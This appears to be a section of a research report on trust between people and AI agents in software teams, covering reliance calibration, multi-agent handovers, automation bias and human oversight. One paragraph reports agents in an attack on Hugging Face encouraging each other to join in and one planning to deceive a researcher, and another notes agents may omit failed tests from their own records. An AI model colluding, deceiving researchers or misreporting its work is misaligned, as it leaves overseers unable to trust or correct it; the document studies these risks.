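### What using AI does to trust between people

An agent can also affect how much the people on a team trust each other. In *Psychological Reactions to Subordinates' LLM Use at Work*, Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman ran a field study and five experiments with real money at stake. Participants in the experiments supervised people hired to write social media posts, learned whether an employee had used AI, and could then accept the employee's report of the hours worked or ask for verification (HealthDay, 2026). They trusted employees who had done the work themselves 68%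 of the time, and those who had used AI 24% of the time.

The supervisors were judging a claim about working hours, not the quality of the posts. They may have had a sensible reason for doubt, because a post that took three minutes with a chatbot can look like an hour's work. But that probably wasn't their only reason, since the penalty shrank when the employer encouraged the use of AI. Encouragement doesn't change how long a post takes to write with a chatbot, so it should not have affected the penalty if the supervisors were worried only about the hours.

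News reports differ on how far encouragement helped. According to HealthDay, it substantially reduced the loss of trust without eliminating it, while People Matters, a news site for personnel managers, writes that the loss was no longer statistically significant. *Lavoro* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, reports both. Both can be true if the remaining loss was too small to distinguish from chance. Encouragement therefore removed much of the penalty, but may not have removed all of it.

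The penalty was similar whether the employer had no policy or banned AI. A manager who says nothing about AI because she doesn't object to it may therefore leave her staff worse off than she intends. A written policy is a form of structural assurance, and here it seems to protect the employee as much as it reassures the supervisor. Neither the importance of the task nor the supervisor's own experience with AI made a consistent difference.

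People Matters also describes the field study, in which academic supervisors trusted graduate students less the more broadly the students used language models. This is only a correlation, and a supervisor who already doubts a student may be quicker to suspect the student of having a chatbot write the thesis.

Other researchers have found similar penalties. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, presents experiments by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll in which people judged AI users more harshly than workers who got help from a colleague or from other software, so they evidently did not object to getting help in itself. Meyers and colleagues found, however, that supervisors thought better of using AI than of copying another person's work.

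One reason may be doubt about who did the work. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* reports a meta-analysis of 13 studies by Christoph Riedl, who found that managers rated work lower once staff admitted that a chatbot had helped, because they assumed the chatbot had done most of it. Staff could avoid this mainly by keeping control of the core task and spelling out their own part in it. A developer on the software team could write in his notes that he designed the new payment feature and that the agent wrote the tests.

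Employees who expect to be penalized for using AI have a reason to hide it. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes work by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who found that people who disclose their AI use lose trust, even with an audience that knows AI well and uses it often. But people lose even more trust if they are exposed later, according to another University of Arizona article on the findings. Hiding AI use therefore preserves more trust on average only if exposure is unlikely. If exposure loses twice as much trust as disclosure, for example, the chance of exposure has to be below one half. The chance is much higher than that on a software team, where the code repository usually records which changes the agent made.

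People also think less of managers who rely heavily on AI to write messages. Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon surveyed 1,100 full-time professionals in the United States about messages written with more or less help from AI. Each participant read a message, sometimes with the prompt behind it, and answered questions about its author, according to PsyPost. SciTechDaily reports that 83% thought a supervisor who had used only a little help was sincere, compared with 40% to 52% for one who had used a lot. The share who found the message professional fell less, from 95% to between 69% and 73%.

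HR Dive reports that employees accept AI writing for routine matters such as meeting reminders, but that managers risk losing trust if they rely on it for messages that call for a human touch. This makes sense if people read a personal message as evidence of benevolence. When the lead thanks the engineer for his night's work, he can infer something about how she sees him from the time she spends on the message. If the agent wrote it from a five-word prompt, he learns much less. If she gave the agent a page of notes on what he did, the message still contains her thoughts, but he can't know that unless she shows him the notes.

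Managers may underestimate the problem. Coman and Cardon found that people are lenient about their own use of AI but more sceptical when a supervisor uses the same amount of help. However, the participants were reacting to a sample message, whereas an engineer who has worked with his lead for years has other evidence of whether she cares.

### Artificial trust: how an agent estimates people

An agent that needs help has to choose whom to ask. Computer scientists call its estimate of whether to rely on a person or another agent "artificial trust". Unlike trust between people, artificial trust is not a willingness to be vulnerable, because the agent itself has little to lose. The team suffers the consequences if the estimate is wrong.

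Ulfert and colleagues explain the estimate using the belief-desire-intention architecture, a standard design for agents. A "belief" in this design is a piece of information the agent currently holds about the world, such as "the first developer is able to review this change". The agent can base this belief on direct experience of the person, recommendations from particular team members, or reputation, meaning the team's general opinion. The result is a number, a percentage or a probability distribution, which the agent uses to decide whether to rely on the person and updates as new evidence comes in.

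The Beta formula is one simple way to calculate such an estimate. Suppose the coding agent needs a reviewer for a database change. The first developer has caught nine of the ten known faults in changes he reviewed, and the second has caught all three in hers. If the agent starts with α = β = 1 for each of them, it estimates 10/12, or 0.83, for him and 4/5, or 0.80, for her. Her estimate is slightly lower because her record, though perfect, is short. If the lead recommends her and the agent treats the recommendation as two more successes, her estimate rises to 6/7, or 0.86, and the agent asks her. The agent's designer has to decide how many successes a recommendation counts as, and the result depends on that choice.

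Ulfert and colleagues expect an agent to judge ability more easily than benevolence, because it can compare measures of performance but has to infer people's feelings from their language and behaviour. Even measures of performance can mislead, because the agent can observe only some of what affects them. If the first developer always takes the hardest changes, he may miss more faults than a less skilled colleague who takes the easy ones. If he answers slowly because he is helping a trainee, the agent may record only the delay.

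These gaps make the objection that artificial trust ranks workers particularly serious. A manager could use an estimate meant for choosing a reviewer to rank the whole team. A developer who learned that a score of 0.80 had counted against her promotion might fairly ask what went into it. The worry is realistic, since Ulfert and colleagues themselves suggest using their framework to detect untrustworthy team members, and making an agent's figures available so that the team can discuss its levels of trust.

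The estimates may also be biased. *ИИ-модели и люди по-разному понимают доверие к человеку. Израильское исследование*, a Russian-language report from the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, describes a comparison of language models with more than a thousand people on decisions such as how much to lend a small-business owner and whether to trust a babysitter. Both favoured characters who seemed competent, honest and kind, but the models weighed each quality separately. The models also tended to treat characters differently by age, religion or gender when everything else was identical, and different models could reach opposite verdicts on the same case.

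Artificial trust is defensible for choosing reviewers, since human colleagues make such estimates all the time and an agent without any would have to pick at random. But an agent's estimates are easier to store, copy and sort than a colleague's impressions, which she usually keeps to herself. The team could keep the benefit and limit the harm by restricting each estimate to one kind of task, deleting it after a few months, and keeping it out of performance reviews. People should also be able to see and correct what the agent has recorded about them. An agent that counts review results and never sees a person's age or religion avoids the most direct source of the bias found in the language models.

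### When agents rely on other agents

AI agents increasingly pass work to each other. Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, compare this with a problem that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. Even if a program behaves correctly, its user depends on the compilers and other tools that produced it, which the user can't directly inspect. Someone who uses the work of AI agents also depends on every agent whose output became another's input.

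In one example workflow, one agent plans a product and others write the requirements, design the architecture, write the code, review it and test it. A developer approves the architecture and doesn't read it again after the coding agent has turned it into code. From then on, she relies on the design agent's decisions as the coding agent implemented them. If the code fails, she may blame the coding agent for a decision it inherited from an earlier agent.

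Pranav V and colleagues argue that the evidence a team should ask for depends on how it relies on the output. Suppose an agent writes a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the team mainly needs to know whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same patch without review, the team also needs to know how bad a failure would be and whether anyone would notice, since a subtle fault may stay hidden until it reaches customers.

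Trust between team members can be classified on two independent scales. The first is how much autonomy the agent has, with assistive trust at the lower end and delegated trust at the higher end. The second is whether the agent's output outlives the exchange that produced it. Process trust applies while agents revise something over several rounds, and propagated trust applies once others build on the result. A mistaken assumption in a draft design does little damage while agents are still discussing it, but much more once somebody has written code that depends on it. Because the scales are independent, a handover can involve both delegated and propagated trust.

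Errors can build up along a chain of agents. If six agents each do their step correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent and never caught, the final product will be sound only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). A good reviewer at the end would help a great deal. But if the reviewer runs on the same language model as the agent that wrote the code, it may overlook the same mistakes and protect the team less than the team expects.

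Pranav V and colleagues propose that each agent attach a short record to whatever it hands over. In their example, the record for an architecture lists the agent that produced it, what that agent checked it against, and one software dependency that remains unchecked. The next agent then knows what to check, instead of treating the whole design as settled. They have not tested the proposal, and they leave open where in the chain someone should validate the records.

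Each agent writes the record of its own work. If it leaves out a failed test, every later agent works from the same incomplete record, so these records need the same outside check as the agent's reports to the team.

Agents may also influence each other much as colleagues do. In the July attack on Hugging Face, one agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to join in, while another dropped a plan to deceive a researcher after a fellow agent objected. A second agent can therefore restrain the first or help it do wrong. Before the software team lets its review agent approve the coding agent's changes, the lead could plant faults in the code and see whether the reviewer still reports them when the coding agent insists the code is fine.

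## Whether well-judged trust makes the team perform better

Calibrated trust, which matches the agent's trustworthiness, improves the team's results only if people also know when to go along with the agent. A team lead may know that her coding agent is right 80% of the time and still accept the 20% of its work that is wrong. In most experiments on this question, an AI gives advice and one person decides, an arrangement that Hughes and Habli hesitate to call a team. These experiments also measure reliance more often than trust.

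People's reported trust roughly predicts what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which explains about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an advice system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A team could therefore correct its beliefs about an agent without any change in the team's results.

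### Telling good advice from bad

Researchers now often measure reliance case by case. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, quote a definition by Schemmer and colleagues, for whom appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Schemmer and colleagues measure it with two rates, whose formulas appear in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024):

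- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the correct answer, out of all cases where they started wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person keeps the correct answer, out of all cases where they started right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose the lead, a developer and the operations engineer each judge whether 100 changes are safe to deploy, then see the agent's opinion and decide. To keep the comparison simple, all three make the same first judgements. The person and the agent are both right about 60 changes, only the person is right about 10, only the agent is right about 20, and neither is right about the other 10. If people keep their answer whenever the agent agrees with them, the number of correct decisions is

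60 + 20 × (relative AI reliance) + 10 × (relative self-reliance)

| Who decides | Switches to correct advice | Resists wrong advice | Follows the agent when they disagree | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who ignores the agent | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 30 | 70 |
| Someone who always follows it | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 80 |
| Lead | 15 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 19 of 30 | 81 |
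| Developer | 19 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 27 of 30 | 81 |
| Engineer | 18 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 19 of 30 | 87 |

The lead and the engineer follow the agent equally often, but the engineer gets six more decisions right. The developer follows it much more often than the lead and gets the same result as the lead. The average level of trust therefore doesn't determine how well people do. The engineer does best because he is better at telling which of the agent's opinions are wrong. This is close to what Lee and See call resolution, applied to single pieces of advice.

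*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss from relying on AI too much or too little overall and the loss from failing to tell cases apart. A simplified version of this distinction works for the table. The best possible score is 90, since nobody is right about the last 10 changes. The lead follows the agent in 19 disagreements. Choosing the best 19 would get 89 decisions right, so she loses one decision through her level of reliance and eight through her choice of cases. The developer follows the agent in 27 disagreements, which limits the best possible score to 83, so he loses seven through his level of reliance and two through his choice of cases. Advice to trust the agent less could help the developer a good deal, but it would do little for the lead.

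### Do people and AI do better together?

The standard evidence on this question used to be *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

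When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, in which the design and the AI's accuracy were the same but the tasks differed.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
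| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. The example of the 100 changes supports part of this. Someone working with a stronger AI can outperform it only if they are right more than half the times they overrule it. The lead overrules the agent 11 times and is right six times, which is just enough. A person who can hardly recognise a fake review is unlikely to be right that often.

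These experiments mostly predate current language models. The same three researchers have since published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It draws on 420 papers, covers only generative AI, and has almost no studies in common with the first. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

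The second figure is larger than in 2024, but this is weak evidence that the problem has grown, because the intervals overlap and the tasks differ. The figure comes from only 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check and not a formal test of reliability. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

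Neither meta-analysis measured whether people's trust was well judged. The losses fit the idea that people often overrule a better AI at the wrong moments, but they could have other causes, such as hurried participants. Even when a team does worse than the AI alone, the law or the risk of harm may still require a person.

### When agreement counts twice

One reason people misjudge advice is that they treat it as new information when it repeats what they already know. Suppose a developer's manual favors a change being safe by three to one, while his own test favors it being unsafe by four to one. Starting from even odds, he should put the odds at four to three that the change is unsafe. The agent tells him that it is safe. If the agent has only read the same manual, he has learned nothing new. But if he treats its opinion as independent evidence, he counts the manual twice, gets odds of nine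 to four that the change is safe, and deploys it.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of it. A worker adds up her own evidence and the AI's to choose between two answers. The model has two capabilities, *H* for the person and *A* for the AI, which measure how informative each one's evidence is. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has, and her trust, *b*, is the weight she gives to the AI. At *b* = 1 she gives its evidence full weight. If she ignores the overlap completely, the probability that she is right is Φ(*r*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

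*r* = (*H* + *bA*) / √(2(*H* + *b*²*A* + 2*bA*λ))

The last term under the root is the penalty for double-counting. The AI makes her less accurate than she is alone if the overlap is above 1 − *b*/2 and the AI is weak enough. The next table shows the formula's results for a person who is right 76% of the time alone (*H* = 1), with an overlap of 0.9.

| AI's accuracy alone | Person's accuracy with full trust (*b* = 1) | Person's accuracy with half trust (*b* = 0.5) |
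|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 59% | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| 65% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| 76% | 76.6% | 76.5% |

With full trust, replacing a 59% AI with a 65% one lowers the person's accuracy, because the better AI gives her more evidence to count twice. Half trust prevents most of this loss, though it makes her slightly less accurate when the AI is as good as she is. Full trust would be best if she accounted correctly for the overlap between her evidence and the AI's. Because she neglects it, trusting the AI too little partly offsets her double counting.

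The differences in the table are below two percentage points, and the data that Kong and colleagues analysed show no such harm. The data come from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two older language models. In the 2,199 pairs of answers analysed, accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with the AI. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The workers gave the AI about 28% of the weight it deserved, and at that level of trust, a weak AI would do harm only if the overlap exceeded 0.86. The data also ruled out that workers ignored the overlap completely. Correlation neglect remains a possible cause of poor results, and a plausible one where an agent works from the team's own documents, but these workers lost accuracy mainly by trusting the AI too little.

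Kong and colleagues also estimated how much workers would have gained from better-calibrated trust. They simulated a rule that chose the worker's answer or the AI's, whichever was more likely to be right given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's actual accuracy on that question.

| AI | Workers with the AI | AI alone | Change under the simulated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% | +2.6 points |
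| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% | −1.4 points |

With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, while the workers did so in 70%. Most of the improvement brought the workers' results closer to what the AI achieved alone. With Llama, the rule did worse than the workers, who could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. The rule also had an advantage no worker has, because the researchers had run each AI up to 50 times on a question to find out how often it was right. The 2.6-point gain therefore seems a generous estimate of what calibrating people's trust in GPT-4o would achieve.

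### Combining judgements or choosing who decides

A team could have software combine the person's and the AI's opinions, or choose between them, instead of relying on the person to judge the AI's advice. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) analysed both methods in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. They use "calibration" in its statistical sense. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the database changes it rates as 80% likely to be safe are safe. A more finely calibrated forecaster is also calibrated within smaller groups, such as changes made on a Friday.

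Bayes' rule is one way to combine an agent's opinion with a person's. Say the agent gives a change an 80% chance of being safe, and the engineer says "safe". His record shows that he says this about 90% of safe changes and 30% of unsafe ones, so his opinion triples the odds from 4:1 to 12:1, which raises the estimate to 92%. But the engineer says "safe" whether he is nearly certain or just leaning that way, and the software can't determine which. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the combined prediction loses the fine calibration of the person's private judgement.

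The rule also assumes that the two opinions are independent once we know whether the change is safe. If the agent and the engineer used the same evidence, 92% is too high, and the software has repeated the error of correlation neglect. In one test, Nalisnick and colleagues combined 28,997 human classifications of images with the predictions of an image classifier. The best-calibrated version of the classifier never produced the best combined prediction. In a second test, on skin lesions, the AI saw an image and a simulated human saw only the patient's age, sex and the location of the lesion. Better calibration of the AI improved the combined prediction in this test. Improving an agent's confidence scores may therefore help a team more if its human members have information the agent lacks.

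Delegation avoids double-counting, because only one party makes each decision. But a person or program has to assign each case to whoever is better at it, and a program can't do this if the person deciding uses information it doesn't have. Suppose the agent is right about 80% of a certain type of change. The engineer is right about 95% of them when he has just spoken to the customer and 60% when he hasn't, and each happens half the time. A program with no data on these conversations would measure his accuracy as 77.5% and send every change to the agent, so 80% of the decisions would be right. With that data, it could send changes to the engineer only when he had just spoken to the customer, and 87.5% would be right. A human lead could get the same result by asking the engineer whether he had spoken to the customer.

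Some evidence favours dividing the work. In *AutoAnalysis*, studies in which people and AI handled different parts of a task reported better results, including when compared with the better of the two working alone (*p* = 0.031). But this comparison is exploratory, and the researchers tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few for a reliable result. Splitting a project into parts is also different from deciding, case by case, whether the person or the AI should answer a given question.

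### Experts who could silence their AI teammates

Among the recent studies, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a team. It observed a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, chose their AI teammates from 16 working agents built on language models. In one type of question, any player, human or AI, could interrupt to answer, and wrong answers lost points. A team could mute an agent that it didn't trust to answer by itself. In the other type, the people first agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer.

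The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active throughout. Together they captured 79% of the gain available with perfect foresight. But they muted an agent at the best moment only 9% of the time. They muted too late 73% of the time, often after the agent had already lost them points, and too early 18% of the time, by almost ten questions on average.

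On the questions they discussed, the teams beat even the strict comparison that most experiments fail.

| Who answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| People before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two agents, picked with hindsight for each question | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams missed roughly 4% to 6% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer (the study's figures differ slightly). They switched from a correct answer to a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had started right. This rate differs from Schemmer's because it also counts cases where the agents were right.

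This is good evidence that people who judge their AI teammates well can work with them to do better than people or AI alone, but the conditions were favourable. The players were experts, and the questions were written so that people and AI would struggle with different things. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so people had plenty to correct. They would have less room to improve on a much more accurate agent.

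The main weakness was false confirmation. When people started with a wrong answer and one of the two agents repeated it, they rejected the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Correlation neglect could explain this if the people and the agent had fallen for the same misleading clue, but so could ordinary reluctance to change one's mind, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

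### What helps people judge advice?

Designers have tried many ways to improve calibration, with mixed success. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that interventions had positive effects in seven, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Nearly all the studies tested novices, so the results may differ for a developer who knows the code.

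Explanations are the most common intervention, and they often make people follow the AI more whether it is right or wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that show similar examples with other kinds. People who saw examples switched to correct advice 0.3% to 32.9% more often than people who saw only which features of the case had mattered (99% interval). But they resisted wrong advice 1.0% to 24.6% less often than people who had no explanation (95% interval). Both intervals are very wide, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

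*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they did not help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The overall score can still rise if people follow a mostly correct AI more often, even if they can't tell when it is right. Someone who follows our coding agent in a random half of the 30 disagreements would expect 75 correct decisions, compared with 78 if they follow it in a random 80%.

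This may also explain why the two meta-analyses differ on explanations. The earlier one found no significant effect, while *AutoAnalysis* linked explanations to a larger improvement over people alone (*p* = 0.002). If today's AI is stronger than most participants, anything that makes them follow it more will improve their results over working alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* tested directly whether explanations help people judge when to rely on the AI. It reanalysed an earlier experiment with three kinds of explanation, in which the AI was about as accurate as the people. None of the three significantly reduced the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, or the loss from failing to distinguish the cases where people should rely on it from those where they shouldn't.

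The content of an explanation may matter more than whether one is given. In the quiz tournament, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But people were also drawn to superficial features such as quotations, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. Similarly, a developer might be impressed by an agent that quotes the manual at length and not check whether the passage applies to his change.

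Different agents' stated confidence scores may not mean the same thing. Quiz teams were right 52.3% of the time when they relied on the confidence scores and 92.4% of the time when they relied on their own knowledge of the subject. Better scores don't necessarily solve this. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people did better when the AI's confidence was skewed than when it was accurate, and one by Cao and colleagues in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated.

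Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez offer an explanation based on what the person knows. Suppose the agent says it is 80% confident about each of 100 changes and is right about 80 of them. But it is right about only four of the 10 changes that the engineer is sure are dangerous. Its confidence is calibrated overall but misleading in the cases where he most needs it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez therefore propose calibrating an AI's confidence separately for each level of the person's own confidence.

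*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports that making people answer first, or otherwise think before they accept advice, reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. This could easily leave the lead in our example worse off. If she switches to correct advice 10 percentage points less often and resists wrong advice 10 points more often, she loses two correct decisions and gains one. She would gain more than she lost if she were better than the agent. The ChatBench workers and the quiz teams all answered first, so those studies can't show whether answering first helped them.

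*Does More Advice Help?* also reports that teaching people about AI improves their reliance on it only if they have certain characteristics. Practice with feedback looks more promising. When the two agents in the quiz tournament disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the correct one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Some of this improvement may have another cause, because there was no comparison group and the questions changed each round. The quiz players also learned the right answer within minutes, while a developer may wait months to find out that a change was faulty.

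### Can moral and institutional trust be calibrated?

Everything so far concerns performance trust, where failures are fairly common and somebody eventually knows the right answer. Trust in an agent's honesty or in its vendor's audit is harder to judge, because failures can be rare and may go unnoticed. Suppose an agent saves the engineer an hour each time he accepts its report unchecked, but a false report wastes 2,000 hours of the team's work. On average, accepting a report unchecked loses the team an hour if one report in 1,000 is false, and saves 48 minutes if one in 10,000 is. After 500 reports, the chance that he has received no false ones is 61% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower, so a clean record is only weak evidence of which rate is right.

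People get even less evidence about whether their institutional trust is well judged. A team lead might choose three audited agents in ten years. Even if one audited agent in five had a serious hidden fault, there would be about a 51% chance that none of hers did. After ten years of good experience, she might feel that her trust in audits was well founded despite having almost no evidence for it.

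*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, in which case it would be impossible to measure how often people were right to switch to it. This problem applies to an agent's opinion on whether to tell a customer about a minor fault, but not to whether the agent's test report left something out, which is a question of fact. The paper also cites earlier work showing that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

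A defender of calibration could reply that people can also learn from the experience of others. If 1,000 teams each receive 500 reports from the same agent, a false-report rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 500 false reports, and one in 10,000 would produce about 50. An organisation that collected these cases could easily tell the two rates apart, and the engineer could base his trust on its figures. A regulator could also record how often agents that passed an auditor's inspection later turned out to have serious faults. Both are ordinary frequencies, so a person's trust can be well or badly calibrated to them.

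The reply is sound but incomplete, because pooled figures include only the failures that somebody discovers and reports. Five known false reports might mean 10 in total if people catch half, or 50 if they catch a tenth. Vendors whose customers check less carefully would also appear more honest. The frequency of false reports also covers only part of moral trust, since the engineer may believe that he is owed an honest report, and no rate can confirm that.

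Another standard for these cases is epistemic responsibility, which means using suitable methods to weigh the evidence for one's beliefs. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that philosophers connect it with appropriate trust. By this standard, the lead's trust in an audit is well judged if she knows what the auditor examined and lowers her trust when she learns that the vendor paid for a favourable result. She can do this without knowing the true rate of hidden faults. But two people who meet this standard can still reach different levels of trust, and neither level is guaranteed to lead to good results.

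When nobody can estimate the rate of false reports well, the team can still make its decision depend less on that rate. If the engineer's agent has no access to the payment system or to customer data, he might lose at most 500 hours to a false report. At one false report in 1,000, he would then lose half an hour per report on average and save an hour, so accepting the reports would save him time overall at either rate.

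## What trust does to human oversight

A team that trusts its agent spends less time checking it, and that saved time is much of the agent's value. But checking is the main way people find out that their trust is misplaced. If a team lead stops reading the agent's changes because the last 300 were fine, she may save an hour a day, but she probably won't notice if the next one is faulty. Tielman and colleagues note that sociologists see trust as a mechanism that reduces social complexity. Trust can do that only if people leave some things unexamined.

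Better agents make this conflict worse. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and find it harder to notice when something goes wrong. Suppose a developer reviews 20 changes a day. If one change in ten is faulty, he sees about two faults a day and has good reason to stay alert, but if one in 1,000 is faulty, he sees one only about every ten weeks.

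### Automation bias and fading attention

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over conflicting information from other sources, even when that information is correct. It can make people follow a wrong instruction, or miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. In one aviation study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced its power.

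Complacency is a closely related problem, in which people watch a machine less carefully because it has been reliable. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice doesn't cure it. Adding a second cockpit crew member didn't reduce automation bias either, so a software team can't assume that two reviewers will be twice as careful as one. Complacency falls sharply when the machine's reliability varies over time. Planting faults in the agent's work may therefore help keep its reviewers alert, besides testing the agent.

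Anthropic has studied a similar problem among users of its coding agent, Claude Code, which originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

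An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fading attention explains only part of the problem, because most testers approved the dangerous command even at the start.

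The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so an engineer responsible for a live service might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text as of 27 July 2026). The requirement does not apply yet, and the current start dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). An agent that writes ordinary business software is probably not covered by either annex.

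*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that Article 14 requires overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it, and to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to override and stop the system. But it is hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias.

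An inspector could easily confirm that an overseer has taken a course on automation bias, but would learn more by planting known faults in the work the overseer reviews and counting how many the overseer catches, as Anthropic did. The regulator would then have to decide what catch rate is good enough, because the word "effective" doesn't specify one.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of naming automation bias in a statute. The Act requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to enable overseers to be aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases the person reading it must review that day.

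### When is a check worth its cost?

Nobody can check everything, so a team needs some way to decide what to check. A simple rule is to check an action when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is faulty, *L* is the loss if the fault gets through, *d* is the chance that the check catches it in time, and *c* is the cost of the check, including any delay. The left side is the average loss that the check prevents.

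Suppose a review costs $40 of a developer's time and catches 60% of faults, and one deployment in 2,000 is faulty (*p* = 0.0005).

| Loss from a faulty deployment | Chance that the review catches it | Average saving | Worth $40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.6 | $15 | No |
| $500,000 | 0.6 | $150 | Yes |
| $500,000 | 0.05 | $12.50 | No |

The agent is equally reliable in all three cases. The first two differ only in what the team could lose, so the lead can reasonably review every change to the payment system and leave changes to the help page unchecked. In the last case, the reviewer catches faults as rarely as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, so a $40 review is not worth its cost even for the payment system. The team would have to improve the review or find another safeguard.

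The rule also shows that skipping a check isn't always a sign of bias. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which over-reliance often reflected a rational trade-off between costs and benefits. But a trade-off that is rational for the reviewer can still be bad for the team, for example if he saves the $40 and someone else bears the loss.

In practice the lead doesn't know *p* and has to estimate it from the agent's record. If a faulty deployment would cost $50,000, a $40 review that catches 60% of faults is worthwhile when more than one deployment in 750 is faulty. If it would cost $500,000, the threshold is one in 7,500. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below the threshold, she would need about 2,250 deployments in a row without a fault in the first case and about 22,500 in the second.

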